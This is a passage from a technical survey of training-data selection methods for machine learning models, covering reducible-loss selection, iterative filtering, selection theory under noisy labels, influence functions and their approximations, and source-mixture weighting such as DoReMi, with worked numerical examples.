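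A better score would ignore the part of the loss that training cannot remove. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, estimate that part with a second model. They developed the method for labelled examples such as captioned photographs of clothes, but the same reasoning applies to documents.

Let D be the data a model has already trained on, z a candidate text, and H a held-out collection drawn from the same source as the training data. The ideal choice is the z that would most improve the model's predictions on H. Training on every candidate to find out would cost far too much, but Bayes's rule offers a way round:

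log p(H | D, z) − log p(H | D) = log p(z | D, H) − log p(z | D)

The left side is how much z helps a model predict H, and the right side is how much H helps it predict z. Because the two are equal, we can train on H and test on each z instead of training on each z and testing on H. The right side equals the loss on z of a model trained on D minus the loss on z of a model trained on both D and H.

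The second model would still need constant retraining as D grows. Mindermann and colleagues replace it with a model trained on H alone, which gives the reducible loss:

reducible loss of z = loss of the current model on z − loss of the held-out model on z

At each step, the training software scores every example in a large random batch and trains on the highest-scoring examples. An example the current model has already learned gets a low score because its loss has little room to fall. A mislabelled example also gets a low score, because both models predict it badly.

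On Clothing-1M, a large set of web images with unreliable labels, this method reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than random selection and ended with accuracy 2 per cent higher. Choosing examples by high loss alone did badly in controlled tests, where it mostly picked examples whose labels the experimenters had corrupted. The held-out model could be weak. The one for Clothing-1M trained for 37 times fewer steps than each main model and reached only 62 per cent accuracy, yet the team reused it for 40 training runs across five model designs.

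### Four texts and what happens to them

Suppose curators apply these rules to a large pool of mostly ordinary web pages. The numbers below are invented. The held-out model is also the reference model for perplexity pruning, and each perplexity rule keeps half the pool.

| Text | Held-out model's loss | Perplexity rank in the pool | Current model's loss | Reducible loss | Rules that keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
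| Cookie notice (easy) | 0.5 | 10th percentile | 0.6 | 0.1 | Low perplexity |
| Introduction to chemistry (learnable) | 2.5 | 60th percentile | 3.5 | 1.0 | Medium perplexity, high perplexity, reducible loss |
| New proof in a specialised field (too advanced) | 5.0 | 98th percentile | 5.1 | 0.1 | High perplexity |
| Random characters | 9.0 | 99th percentile | 9.0 | 0.0 | High perplexity |

Every rule that removes the random characters also removes the proof. Medium-perplexity selection drops both because their losses are too high. Reducible-loss selection also compares the current model with the held-out model, and it drops the proof because the held-out model predicts it almost as badly.

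Mindermann and colleagues call the held-out model's loss "irreducible", which is misleading for the proof. Its loss of 5.0 reflects only what a small model failed to learn from a collection with little advanced mathematics. If the curators trained a stronger model on more mathematics, its loss on the proof might fall to 3.0. The reducible loss would then be 2.1, and the proof would rank above the chemistry text. No held-out collection could lower the loss on random characters in this way. So the score can separate hard text from noise only where the held-out model has learned enough to predict the hard text. The curators wouldn't have to understand the proof, but they would have to find related text to train on.

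A weak held-out model distorts selection more as training goes on. Suppose the large model's loss on the proof falls to 4.0 while the small model's stays at 5.0. The proof then scores −1.0, lower than random characters, even if the large model still has much to learn from it. The texts on which the large model most outperforms the small one would be selected last.

Mindermann and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method passes over unusual examples, because if two examples have the same loss, the one that resembles more of the data should help more on a test drawn from the same source. That is reasonable for sorting photographs of clothes, but it works against advanced text, which is rare almost by definition.

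Curators with enough computing power might keep the noise along with the hard text, because Mohri and colleagues found that even scrambled pages mostly helped larger models.

### Filtering in rounds

All of these rules can permanently drop a text based on one model's score. Nicolicioiu and colleagues instead score the whole dataset again as the model improves. They work with CLIP models, which learn to give similar numerical representations to matching images and captions. Noise here means a caption that doesn't describe its image.

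The Self-Filtering procedure starts with ordinary training on all the data. The model then scores every pair by how similar its representations of the two items are. The procedure adds a second copy of the top 30 per cent to the full dataset, draws a new training set of the original size from this combined pool, and continues training. After several rounds, the selection may differ considerably from the first.

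Filtering never removes a pair permanently. The combined pool is 1.3 times the size of the original, so an unselected pair turns up about 77 per cent as often as it would without filtering, and a selected pair about 154 per cent as often. If the early model scores a difficult but correct pair badly, the model can still learn from that pair and select it in a later round.

On 11.5 million pairs, eight rounds of this raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 9.0 to 9.6 per cent. A model trained from scratch on the final mixture reached 9.9 per cent, about the same as the 9.8 per cent from a mixture in which OpenAI's larger CLIP model picked the favoured pairs. The average over 38 tasks improved by less than a point, no more than the spread between repeated runs. Training only on the pairs OpenAI's model picked gave 7.3 per cent on ImageNet, worse than no filtering.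 OpenAI's model also has trouble with subjects that appeared after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle, so a filter built on it could easily mistake new material for noise.

A second experiment tested whether a model can pick better data than it was trained on. The team trained four models from scratch, one after another, each on the 30 per cent of pairs that the previous one had scored highest. Their average scores were 13.5, 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6 per cent. So a model that learned from unfiltered pairs selected better training data for its successor, with no outside help. It was a poor use of computing, though, because a single model trained on all the data for as many steps as the four combined scored 18.4 per cent.

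Nicolicioiu and colleagues say their method reduces but does not eliminate the confusion between hard and noisy examples. They tested it only on fairly small image datasets, and they measured noise as a mismatch between picture and caption, which has no obvious counterpart in a plain text document.

### A selector that only has to beat guessing

In *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) study how weak a selector can be and still help. In their setup, curators have a large pool of unlabeled examples and a surrogate, a model that predicts labels better than random guessing. They use the surrogate to choose some of the examples, obtain the true labels for those, and train a new model on them.

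For a yes-or-no label, let p(x) be the surrogate's probability that the answer for example x is yes. The curators keep x with probability

π(x) = min(1, c · [p(x)(1 − p(x))]^α)

where the constant c sets how many examples they keep in total. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the surrogate gives even odds. A positive α therefore favours hard examples, a negative α favours easy ones, and α = 0 means random selection. With α = 0.5, an example at even odds is about five times as likely to be kept as one with a probability of 99 per cent. With α = 2, it is more than 600 times as likely.

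The team tried this on 34,345 images from a camera on a moving car. The task was to detect whether an image showed a car. They trained a strong surrogate on 14,720 other images and a weak one on 1,472. Selecting hard images beat training on the full set, as long as the selection kept at least about 40 per cent of it. The two surrogates performed alike, but the weak one did better when the team cut the pool to 3,434 images.

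The improvement did not come from extra labels used to train the surrogate. The 1,472 images used to train the weak surrogate and the 60 per cent of the pool add up to about 22,000 labels, compared with 34,345 in the full set.

The theory explains why discarding correctly labelled data can help simple models such as linear and logistic regression. If the real pattern doesn't fit the form of the model, no parameter setting is right for every input, and some examples make the overall fit worse. Ordinary training gives these examples the same weight as any other, so removing them can reduce the error. If the model has the right form and there are many examples for each parameter, this kind of selection can't beat training on the full sample.

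Kolossov and colleagues also explain why a better surrogate doesn't always select better. They show that curators should plan for the worst case consistent with the surrogate's probabilities instead of treating those probabilities as correct. In one of their examples, the number of labels a group of examples should get is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Suppose the surrogate estimates p at 1 per cent for some group but could be wrong by ten percentage points. The square root is about 0.10 at 1 per cent and 0.31 at 11 per cent, so the cautious plan gives this group about three times the weight. An accurate surrogate can therefore select badly if its probabilities are too extreme. This might be why the weak surrogate did better on the small pool, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

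Too strong a preference for hard examples can also make results worse. When selection kept less than 30 per cent of the images, a mild preference (α = 0.5) did much better than a strong one or taking only the hardest images. In simulations with few examples per parameter, favouring easy examples often worked better. Selecting examples by influence, their estimated effect on the trained model, can also fall well short of the best possible selection.

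All of these results depend on getting true labels after the selection. The surrogate selects which images someone should label, and its predictions never enter the training data. If the surrogate assigns equal probability to two labels for a blurred photograph, the photograph still gets the correct label before it is used for training.

Pretraining text is different because the label is the next token, which comes with the document. If a selector picks a page of garbage, the model trains on it uncorrected. These results therefore support using a weak model to decide which problems to send to an expert or a proof checker, but they are much weaker evidence that one can choose among finished texts of unknown quality.

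### When the labels may be wrong

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, remove the assumption that the labels are true. In their model each example is a list of d random numbers, x, and its label is yes or no depending on which side of a boundary x falls. A vector w defines the boundary, and the label is the sign of x·w. There are three such vectors:

- The truth, w*, gives the correct labels.
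- The generator, w_g, gives the labels in the training data.
- The oracle, w_o, decides which examples to keep, so it is the selector.

Two boundaries give different labels only to examples that lie in the wedge between them. The share of examples in the wedge is the angle between the vectors divided by 180 degrees. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the generator and the truth, the generator's error rate is

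error = arccos(ρ)/π

The generator mislabels no examples when ρ = 1, 14 per cent when ρ = 0.9, 33 per cent when ρ = 0.5, and half, the same as guessing, when ρ = 0. The same formula gives the selector's error rate from ρ*, the cosine of the angle between the selector and the truth.

An example is hard if it lies close to the selector's boundary and easy if it lies far away. The main theorem compares rules that keep the same share of the data, when there is far more data than the student model needs:

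- If the generator and the selector are both nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error.
- If the generator is poor and the selector is nearly perfect, keeping the easiest examples does.

Hard examples give the most information about where the true boundary lies, but a poor generator also makes most of its mistakes on them. Even a poor generator is usually right about examples far from the boundary.

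The theorem ranks only selections of equal size, so it doesn't show that either rule beats using all the data. In simulations that compared hard examples with random ones, using all the data was best unless data was plentiful and the generator was accurate. In that case, a small selection of hard examples was best.

### What a poor selector can do

Both halves of the theorem assume a nearly perfect selector, which is exactly what curators lack when the data is beyond their judgment. The proof in the appendix uses a more general formula that also covers poor selectors. Write ρ_g for the cosine of the angle between the selector and the generator. With unlimited data, the student's error is

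error = (1/π) arccos[(ρ* + jκ)/√(1 + j²)], where κ = (ρ − ρ_g ρ*)/√(1 − ρ_g²)

j depends on which examples the rule keeps. If it keeps everything, the student learns the generator's boundary, including its mistakes. If it keeps only the very easiest examples, j is close to zero and the student learns the selector's boundary, even though the selector supplies no labels, because the generator nearly always agrees with the selector on examples far from the selector's boundary. Keeping hard examples moves the student away from the generator less than any other selection of the same size.

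The choice between hard and easy examples therefore depends on whether the student should move towards the selector. If the generator is perfect, any such movement does harm, so keeping hard examples is the best of the equal-sized selections even when the selector is poor. (The printed proof swaps the theorem's two cases, but the formula supports both.) If the selector makes all the generator's mistakes and more of its own, the curators should ignore it and keep every example.

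Suppose ρ and ρ* are both 0.8, so the generator and the selector are each wrong about 20.5 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, so ρ_g is 0.64. With the best threshold for keeping easy examples, the formula gives a student error of about 15.5 per cent. The student is more accurate than both the labels it trained on and the selector that chose them. If the generator and the selector had made exactly the same mistakes, no threshold would have helped.

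This result applies to straight boundaries and unlimited random data, which is far from the situation of language models. The appendix includes simulations with a selector that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and they match the formulas closely. For curators, a selector's independence from the source of the labels can matter as much as its accuracy. A model that filters text written by a near-copy of itself has little independence, even if it scores well on tests.

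Dohmatob and colleagues also tested whether the better choice switches from easy to hard examples with real images. They trained a network on some or all of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million photographs, then used it both to label images and to choose which to keep. Keeping easy examples worked better when the network had learned from only 160,000 photographs, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from the full set, and the result then came close to training on the true labels.

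### Why a thousand examples can be enough, or far too few

The same theory might explain two seemingly conflicting results about mathematical reasoning. Both come from fine-tuning Qwen2.5 32B, an open language model, and testing it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students. In a project called s1, the model scored 16.5 per cent on the 2024 exam without fine-tuning, 53.3 per cent when fine-tuned on 59,000 worked solutions, and 56.7 per cent when fine-tuned on only 1,000 of those solutions, chosen for quality and difficulty.

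Another team looked only at the hardest AIME questions, where the score rose from 28.4 per cent with 1,000 examples to 52.1 per cent with 10,000 and 64.9 per cent with a million.

Dohmatob and colleagues argue that the base model is a strong generator for typical questions, so it needs only a few difficult examples to refine what it has already learned. It is a weak generator for the hardest questions, where it lacks basic skills that a small selection can't supply. If they are right, a curator who tunes a selection to the average score may throw away data the model needs for the hardest questions.

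The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The 2024 exam had 30 questions, so 53.3 and 56.7 per cent correspond to 16 and 17 correct answers. A difference of one question doesn't show that 1,000 examples did better than 59,000, though it is remarkable that they did as well. The results for hard questions come from several datasets, and a set of 114,000 examples scored 47.9 per cent, below the set of 10,000, so size was not the only factor.

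The theory also fits the experiments only loosely. Its generator is whatever labels the training data, which in projects like s1 is a stronger model that writes the solutions, while the base model is the student. The results are consistent with a simpler explanation, that a model needs few examples to bring out skills it mostly has and many to learn new ones.

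## Influence functions: selecting data by its estimated effect

Quality classifiers and difficulty scores measure properties that curators hope correlate with usefulness. Influence methods try to estimate usefulness directly, without anyone having to judge whether a text is good. They score each text by estimating how much training on it would lower the model's loss on a target set of examples on which the model should improve.

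The obvious way to measure a text's effect on a model is to train the model twice, once with the text and once without it. For a million texts, that means a million extra training runs. Decades ago, statisticians developed an estimate that requires less computation. Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

### Deriving the formula

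Suppose a model has finished training on n examples, so its parameters θ̂ minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). The gradient, ∇L, is a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss L rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂. It is a table that gives how fast each slope of R changes as each parameter increases.

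Now give one training example z a little extra weight, ε:

1. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), which moves the best parameters by a small step Δθ.
2. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so ∇R + ε∇L(z) = 0 at the new parameters.
3. ∇R was zero at the old parameters, and after a small step it is about HΔθ. Therefore HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
4. Solving for the step gives Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. This step changes the target loss by about ∇L(target, θ̂)ᵀΔθ.

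Dividing the last result by ε gives the influence of z:

influence(z) = −∇L(target, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If the influence of z is negative, extra weight on z lowers the target loss, so curators look for the most negative values. (Some papers reverse the sign.) Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in target loss is −influence(z)/n.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Training on z can move the parameters a long way in directions where the average loss is flat, but hardly at all where it curves steeply, because moving them there would raise the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang showed the effect of including the inverse Hessian with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left it out, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. The full formula identified many of those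 7s as harmful. They were correctly labelled, but by the model's measure they were so unlike the test image that training on them made the model less likely to classify that image as a 7.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose the model is one number, θ, and its loss on an example z is (θ − z)². The training examples are 1, 2 and 6, so the best θ is their average, 3. The target is 4, so the target loss is (3 − 4)² = 1. The target's gradient is 2(3 − 4) = −2, and the Hessian is 2. The example 6 has gradient 2(3 − 6) = −6, so its influence is −(−2) × ½ × (−6) = −6.

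| Example | Gradient | Influence | Predicted change in target loss if removed | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | −1.33 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.67 | −0.75 |
| 6 | −6 | −6 | +2.00 | +5.25 |

The formula gets every sign right. The sizes are rough because removing one of three examples is a large change. Koh and Liang used a simple model trained on 55,000 images of digits, and their predictions closely matched the results of removing an image and retraining.

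Adding the scores together is also unreliable. Removing either 1 or 2 alone lowers the target loss, and the predictions for the two removals sum to a drop of 2. But removing both would leave the model to train only on 6, and its target loss would rise from 1 to 4. Curators who pick millions of texts by their individual scores assume that such interactions are mostly small.

### Making it affordable

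For a model with p parameters and n training examples, the exact calculation takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, and inverting it takes around 10²⁷ operations, about twice as many as Mohri and colleagues estimate for the largest training runs. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian by approximating the product of its inverse and the target gradient. They do this once, and then each training example needs only its own gradient and a dot product. Even this takes too much computation for large language models, so later methods rely on more approximation.

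The crudest approximation, gradient similarity, drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. One plain gradient step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, so it changes the target loss by about −η times the dot product. Gradient similarity therefore estimates the effect of a single training step rather than of full retraining.

K-FAC uses a simplified Hessian that treats each layer separately. It builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the error signals coming back. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full table would have 10¹² entries. The two small tables have two million entries in total, and software can invert them separately.

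Another approach shortens the gradients. Multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix turns it into a much shorter list, and the dot products between gradients stay the same on average. *OPUS* describes a projection that reduces the gradient of one large weight matrix from about 10 million numbers to 8,192. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built an influence method on this idea. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives its scores as

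τ(z) = φ(z)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

where φ(z) is the target's shortened gradient and Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples. The small table ΦᵀΦ does the job of the Hessian, and Q gives more weight to examples the model still predicts badly. (Here a high score means that an example raises whatever output the curators are tracking.)

Influence scores become unreliable if curators shorten the gradients too much. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that projecting gradients from d numbers to k can shrink true influence in proportion to k/d, while the bound on the scores of unrelated examples shrinks only with the square root of k/d. If k/d is one in 10,000, true influence may shrink 10,000-fold and the scores of unrelated examples only a hundredfold, so an influential example may no longer stand out.

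Park and colleagues also proposed a test for all such methods. They train models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, and check whether the predictions rank the models in the same order as their actual outputs. Standard influence functions did poorly on this test with neural networks. Datamodels did best, but they fit a linear formula to the results of retraining and may need tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. In tests on image classification and language inference, TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

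Curators can also measure the effect of a few texts and predict it for the rest. *MATES* (2024) pauses training at regular intervals, takes one training step on each text in a sample, and records how each step changes the loss on the target set. It then trains a small model to predict those changes from the text alone. The small model scores the whole pool. *MATES* adds some random noise to the scores and picks the highest-scoring texts as the next training data.

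A more exact method treats the entire training run as one calculation and differentiates it. The result, a metagradient, measures how the final loss would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each example. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents an algorithm that computes metagradients exactly for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. Under standard training routines, they are of little use because the final loss responds so unevenly to changes in the data that a metagradient at one point predicts little about nearby points. The researchers therefore redesigned the training routine to make the response smoother. In a competition for selecting image-caption pairs, their selection improved results twice as much as the previous leader's.

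### What the selections gain

Engstrom and colleagues treat data selection as an optimisation problem. Given a target task and a training procedure, they look for the subset of data that would produce the lowest loss on that task. They estimate this loss as a sum of scores, one for each selected text, so they can minimise the estimate by taking the best-scoring texts.

*LESS* (2024) applies influence to fine-tuning by comparing compressed gradients of candidate examples with those of a few examples of the target task. It first scales all the gradients to the same size so that it doesn't favour short examples, which tend to have larger gradients. Training on the top 5 per cent gave scores 2 to 5 points higher than training on a random 5 per cent, and often beat training on the full dataset. LESS was better at finding examples that need the same kind of reasoning as the target task, whereas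 selection by word overlap or general similarity tended to match the task's topic. Data selected with one model also helped others, so curators can reuse a selection across models.

The gains in pretraining are smaller. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with random selection and MATES on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 25 billion tokens of web text.

| Selection | Total compute (10¹⁹ operations) | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
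|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.67 | 46.4% |
| MATES | 19.97 | 47.5% |
| BLISS | 19.53 | 47.9% |

MATES added 13 per cent to the compute used for training, mostly to run the small predictor over the pool. For a 410-million-parameter model, it added 28 per cent.

BLISS estimates the effect of data over several training steps instead of one. A small score model assigns weights to texts, a small proxy model trains on the weighted texts, and BLISS uses the proxy's loss on the target set to adjust the weights. It also trains the proxy to imitate the large model's predictions, so that both benefit from similar data. In a comparison on the 410-million-parameter model, this imitation made the proxy fit its training data less well but raised the large model's average accuracy by 1.4 points.

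The 1-billion-parameter model reached MATES's final accuracy 1.7 times faster with BLISS. However, it scored lower than a model trained on randomly selected data on three of the nine tasks, including a test of logical reasoning. The target set was LAMBADA, in which models predict the last word of a passage, and the gains were largest on tasks such as choosing a plausible continuation. The selection also carried over to a larger model. Hao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on data selected for the 1-billion-parameter one, and it reached 49.0 per cent accuracy with BLISS's data and 47.6 per cent with MATES's.

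Influence can also guide the choice of problems for reinforcement learning, where the model writes the solutions itself. However, a problem has no gradient until the model has attempted it. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* that generating answers took about nine times as long as the training calculations on them. They therefore had the initial model answer every problem several times before training, and reused those answers to estimate influence throughout training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, selecting 10 per cent of the problems at each stage cut the number of training steps by a factor of 2.66.

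### A rough estimate can select better

Ordinary gradient calculations need a lot of memory, because the software must store the model's intermediate results and then work backwards through them. *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this backward pass. It nudges the parameters in random directions and records how the target loss changes, which gives a noisy estimate of the target gradient. It estimates the effect of the inverse Hessian in a similar way and arrives at a single direction in which to move the parameters. It then compares each candidate's loss before and after a small move in that direction. A candidate scores well if its loss and the target loss improve together.

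He and colleagues used this to pick 10,000 of 200,000 examples for fine-tuning Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model. For one version of the calculation, peak memory fell from 15.8 gigabytes to 2.0. Scoring all the candidates still took about 32 hours, compared with 40 hours using exact gradients.

The best ZOIF selection averaged 51.97 per cent on three benchmarks, against 51.68 for LESS and 49.70 for random selection. Nearly all of its lead over random selection came from the reading test SQuAD, where it scored 77.2 against 69.5. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 1.2 points lower than random selection, and every selection left the model worse than before fine-tuning.

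He and colleagues also compared the noisy estimates with the exact gradients they were meant to approximate, using four treatments of the Hessian. In all four, the data selected with the noisy estimates gave a higher average score, by 0.03 to nearly 4 points. Some of these gaps are within the spread between repeated runs. Still, if more accurate influence scores reliably gave better selections, the exact gradients should have produced the higher scores.

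### What the top-ranked examples contain

Curators could trust influence scores more if they knew that the highest-scoring examples were the ones that taught the model a particular skill. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They chose a feature of language, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and removed every sentence containing it from a training corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left.

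Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the model trained without the removed sentences got wrong, because those sentences had probably taught the full model to answer these questions. Three influence methods then ranked about 5 million training sentences by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct test sentence over a wrong version, such as "the boy hurt herself". If the scores worked perfectly, the top of each ranking would consist of removed sentences.

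On average, the scores favoured those sentences. For the largest model trained on general text, up to 86 per cent of the best method's ten highest-ranked sentences contained the feature when it was a phrase like "there are few cars". The figure was at most 51 per cent for word order in questions and for words like "anymore", and at most 30 per cent for pronouns like "himself", although a simple keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time. Facts were also hard to trace. At best, 35 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and the figure was 26 per cent in a model trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

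Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" lacks the reflexive pronoun but can teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine words. This is acceptable to curators, who want text that helps teach a skill even if it doesn't display it. Other results look more like faults in the scoring. In the Wikipedia model, 22 per cent of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same size, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight. LESS scales its gradients in the same way, but does so to keep short examples from being favoured.

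The test is limited as a guide to selection because the models were small, the team trained each one only once, and nobody trained a new model on the top-ranked sentences to see whether it would learn the skill. But it shows that a high score is weak evidence about why a text is useful, so curators can't safely infer from the top-ranked texts what kind of text would help the model.

### Scores that change with the model and the task

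Influence is local to one state of the model, so a text's score can change as training goes on.

Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, measured how fast influence scores change during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of computer code and saved copies at intervals. They used these copies to score 20,000 new code samples, taking one training step on each sample and recording the change in loss on programming problems. The ranking after 20 billion tokens had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking after 100 billion. Later rankings were more stable, with a correlation of 0.69 between 80 and 100 billion tokens. Very harmful scores persisted more consistently than very helpful ones, which suggests that influence, like a quality classifier, is more dependable for removing bad data than for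 finding the best.

The ranking also depended on the task. Scores for one benchmark of data-science problems correlated negatively (as low as −0.38) with scores for a set of short programming exercises, so some code that helped with one made the other worse. On average, C++ samples helped no more with C++ exercises than samples in other languages did. But their scores varied more, so they included some of the most helpful samples and some of the most harmful.

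The two rules examined in earlier sections take less compute, but neither could replace these measurements. Neither perplexity nor GPT-4o's educational ratings distinguished the high-influence samples from the rest.

Selecting by directly measured influence worked to some extent. Further training on the top half of the samples generally gave better results than training on the bottom half, although Xing and colleagues didn't compare the top half with a random half. Measuring every text this way takes far too much compute for a large corpus, so they also tried the MATES procedure and trained a small model to predict the scores. The correlation between its predictions and the measured values never exceeded about 0.16, even when it was trained on 80,000 measured samples, and the data it selected were not significantly better than random data. MATES had produced a modest gain on general web text.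 Code may be harder because small differences in a program matter more, or because the tasks affect the scores in conflicting ways.

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) found a similar drift without using a target task. They counted a text as influential if training on it moved the model closer to its final parameters. Across 18 training runs, literary texts contributed more early on, and scientific and technical texts became more important later. Texts that a finished model predicted poorly contributed more than their share in the middle of training. Because this measure takes the final parameters as the goal, curators can use it to describe how a model developed but not to determine whether other data would have produced a better one.

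These results are evidence against ranking a corpus once and training on the top-ranked texts. A text dropped because it didn't help a model early in training might have helped later, and the most advanced texts are probably the most likely to be wrongly dropped.

### Redundant choices

Scoring texts one by one also tends to fill the selection with near-copies, because each copy gets the same high score no matter how many are already selected.

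*OPUS* deals with both the drift and the repetition by choosing data during training. At every step, the software looks at a small group of candidates and keeps half of them. Its score, for which higher is better, is

score(z) = η⟨u_z, g⟩ − η²⟨u_z, G⟩

Here g is the target gradient, and u_z is the direction in which z would move the parameters, taking into account that modern training software rescales gradients before applying them. G is the sum of these directions for the texts already chosen for this step, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The first term rewards movement that helps the target, and the second penalises movement that repeats what the chosen texts already do.

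Suppose a model has two parameters, a learning rate η of 0.5 and a target gradient of (1, 1). Page A has the direction (2, 0), page B is an exact copy of A, and page C has the direction (0, 1.5). At first A and B each score 1 and C scores 0.75. Once A is in the batch, B's score drops to 1 − 0.25 × 4 = 0, while C's stays at 0.75, so C ranks first. The software then draws the next page at random, favoring pages with higher scores, in case the target gradient is misleading.

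OPUS adds 4.7 per cent to the compute used in training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on general web text averaged 41.8 per cent over ten benchmarks with OPUS, compared with 40.3 per cent with random selection. In a second experiment, OPUS could select only from web pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had rated 3 out of 5, while the competing methods could use pages rated 4 or 5. OPUS still had the highest average, at 45.0 per cent.

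That result suggests that a classifier's rating of a page can be a poor guide to how much a model will gain from it. But the target gradient came from web pages chosen for their similarity to the same ten benchmarks, which gave OPUS an advantage. To save time, OPUS also scores each 6,144-token sequence from only 512 of its tokens, so most of a text has no effect on its score. The penalty for repetition applies only within a single training step, so the model still sees too many similar texts if they are selected at every step.

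### Selecting text that nobody understands

No one has to understand the texts to make these calculations. A page of advanced algebra gets a good score if training on it helps the model solve the target problems, even if no one on the team could follow it. The curators only need a set of problems with correct answers. Xing and colleagues used at most 200 problems for each programming task, and a set that small can guide the choice among billions of documents. This puts curators in a much better position than if they used a quality classifier, which has to learn from examples of the good text itself.

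Curators still have to get the target right, because an error in it can reverse the selection. Suppose someone recorded the target in the one-parameter model as 2 instead of 4. The target gradient would be +2 instead of −2, so every influence would change sign, and the example 6 would go from most helpful to most harmful. If curators had built a target set from the physics specialists' original solutions, the incorrect solutions would have raised the scores of texts that lead a model to the same errors.

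A correct target can also be too easy. If the target were 3, which the model already predicts perfectly, its gradient would be zero, and so would every influence. Target problems the model has mastered therefore don't help identify which data it should learn from next, and any ranking based on them is mostly noise. A useful target set has to contain problems that are hard for the model but that the curators can still answer correctly.

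As models improve, fewer problems meet both conditions. Xing and colleagues had trouble even with a small model, because one of their benchmarks had no reference solutions. They had a larger model write the solutions, but recognised that it could not guarantee a correct one for every problem, and they left particularly complex problems out of the target set.

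## Searching for the best mixture of sources

Influence methods estimate how each text affects a model. Curators can also measure the effect of whole sources, such as web pages, code or patents, to decide how much of each to include. They train small models on different proportions of these sources, then train the large model on the proportions that scored best. They need a target score and a source label for each document, but they don't have to judge the documents themselves.

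### A search with a training run inside it

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, define a mixture as a list of weights k = (k₁, …, kₙ), one for each source. No weight is negative, and together they sum to one. During training, the software picks source i with probability kᵢ and draws a text from it. The curators then have a two-level problem:

- Inner level: θ(k) = the parameters that minimise the average training loss on text drawn with weights k
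- Outer level: k* = the weights that minimise the validation loss of θ(k)

Each mixture tried at the outer level requires a full training run at the inner level. Ten sources with weights in steps of 10 per cent allow 92,378 mixtures, which is too many to try them all.

Some curators skip the search and use a rule. Proportional sampling weights each source by how much text it has. Temperature sampling raises those shares to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one, which increases the share of small sources when T is above 1. XLM-R, a multilingual model, was trained with T = 3.33. With only two languages, one of which had 10 per cent of the text, this setting would give the smaller one 34 per cent of the training. These rules need almost no computation, and Chen and colleagues note that many developers still start from them.

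### Raising the weight of sources where a model lags

DoReMi, an algorithm from Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, adjusts the weights while a small model trains:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Start training a proxy model of the same size. At each step, compute its excess loss on every source, which is its loss minus the reference model's. Tokens that the proxy already predicts better count as zero.
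3. Multiply each source's weight by e raised to its excess loss, then rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Average the weights over the whole run and train the large model on the result.

Suppose two sources have equal weights and excess losses of 0.2 and 0.1. The multipliers are 1.22 and 1.11, so the new weights are 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. This small change compounds over many steps.

Xie and colleagues used two 280-million-parameter models to set the source weights for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. Compared with a model trained on the default mixture, the large model averaged 6.5 points higher accuracy on five tests of factual questions, reading and word prediction. It also reached the other model's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Training the two small models took 8 per cent of the compute used to train the large one.

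| Source in the Pile | Default weight | DoReMi weight |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
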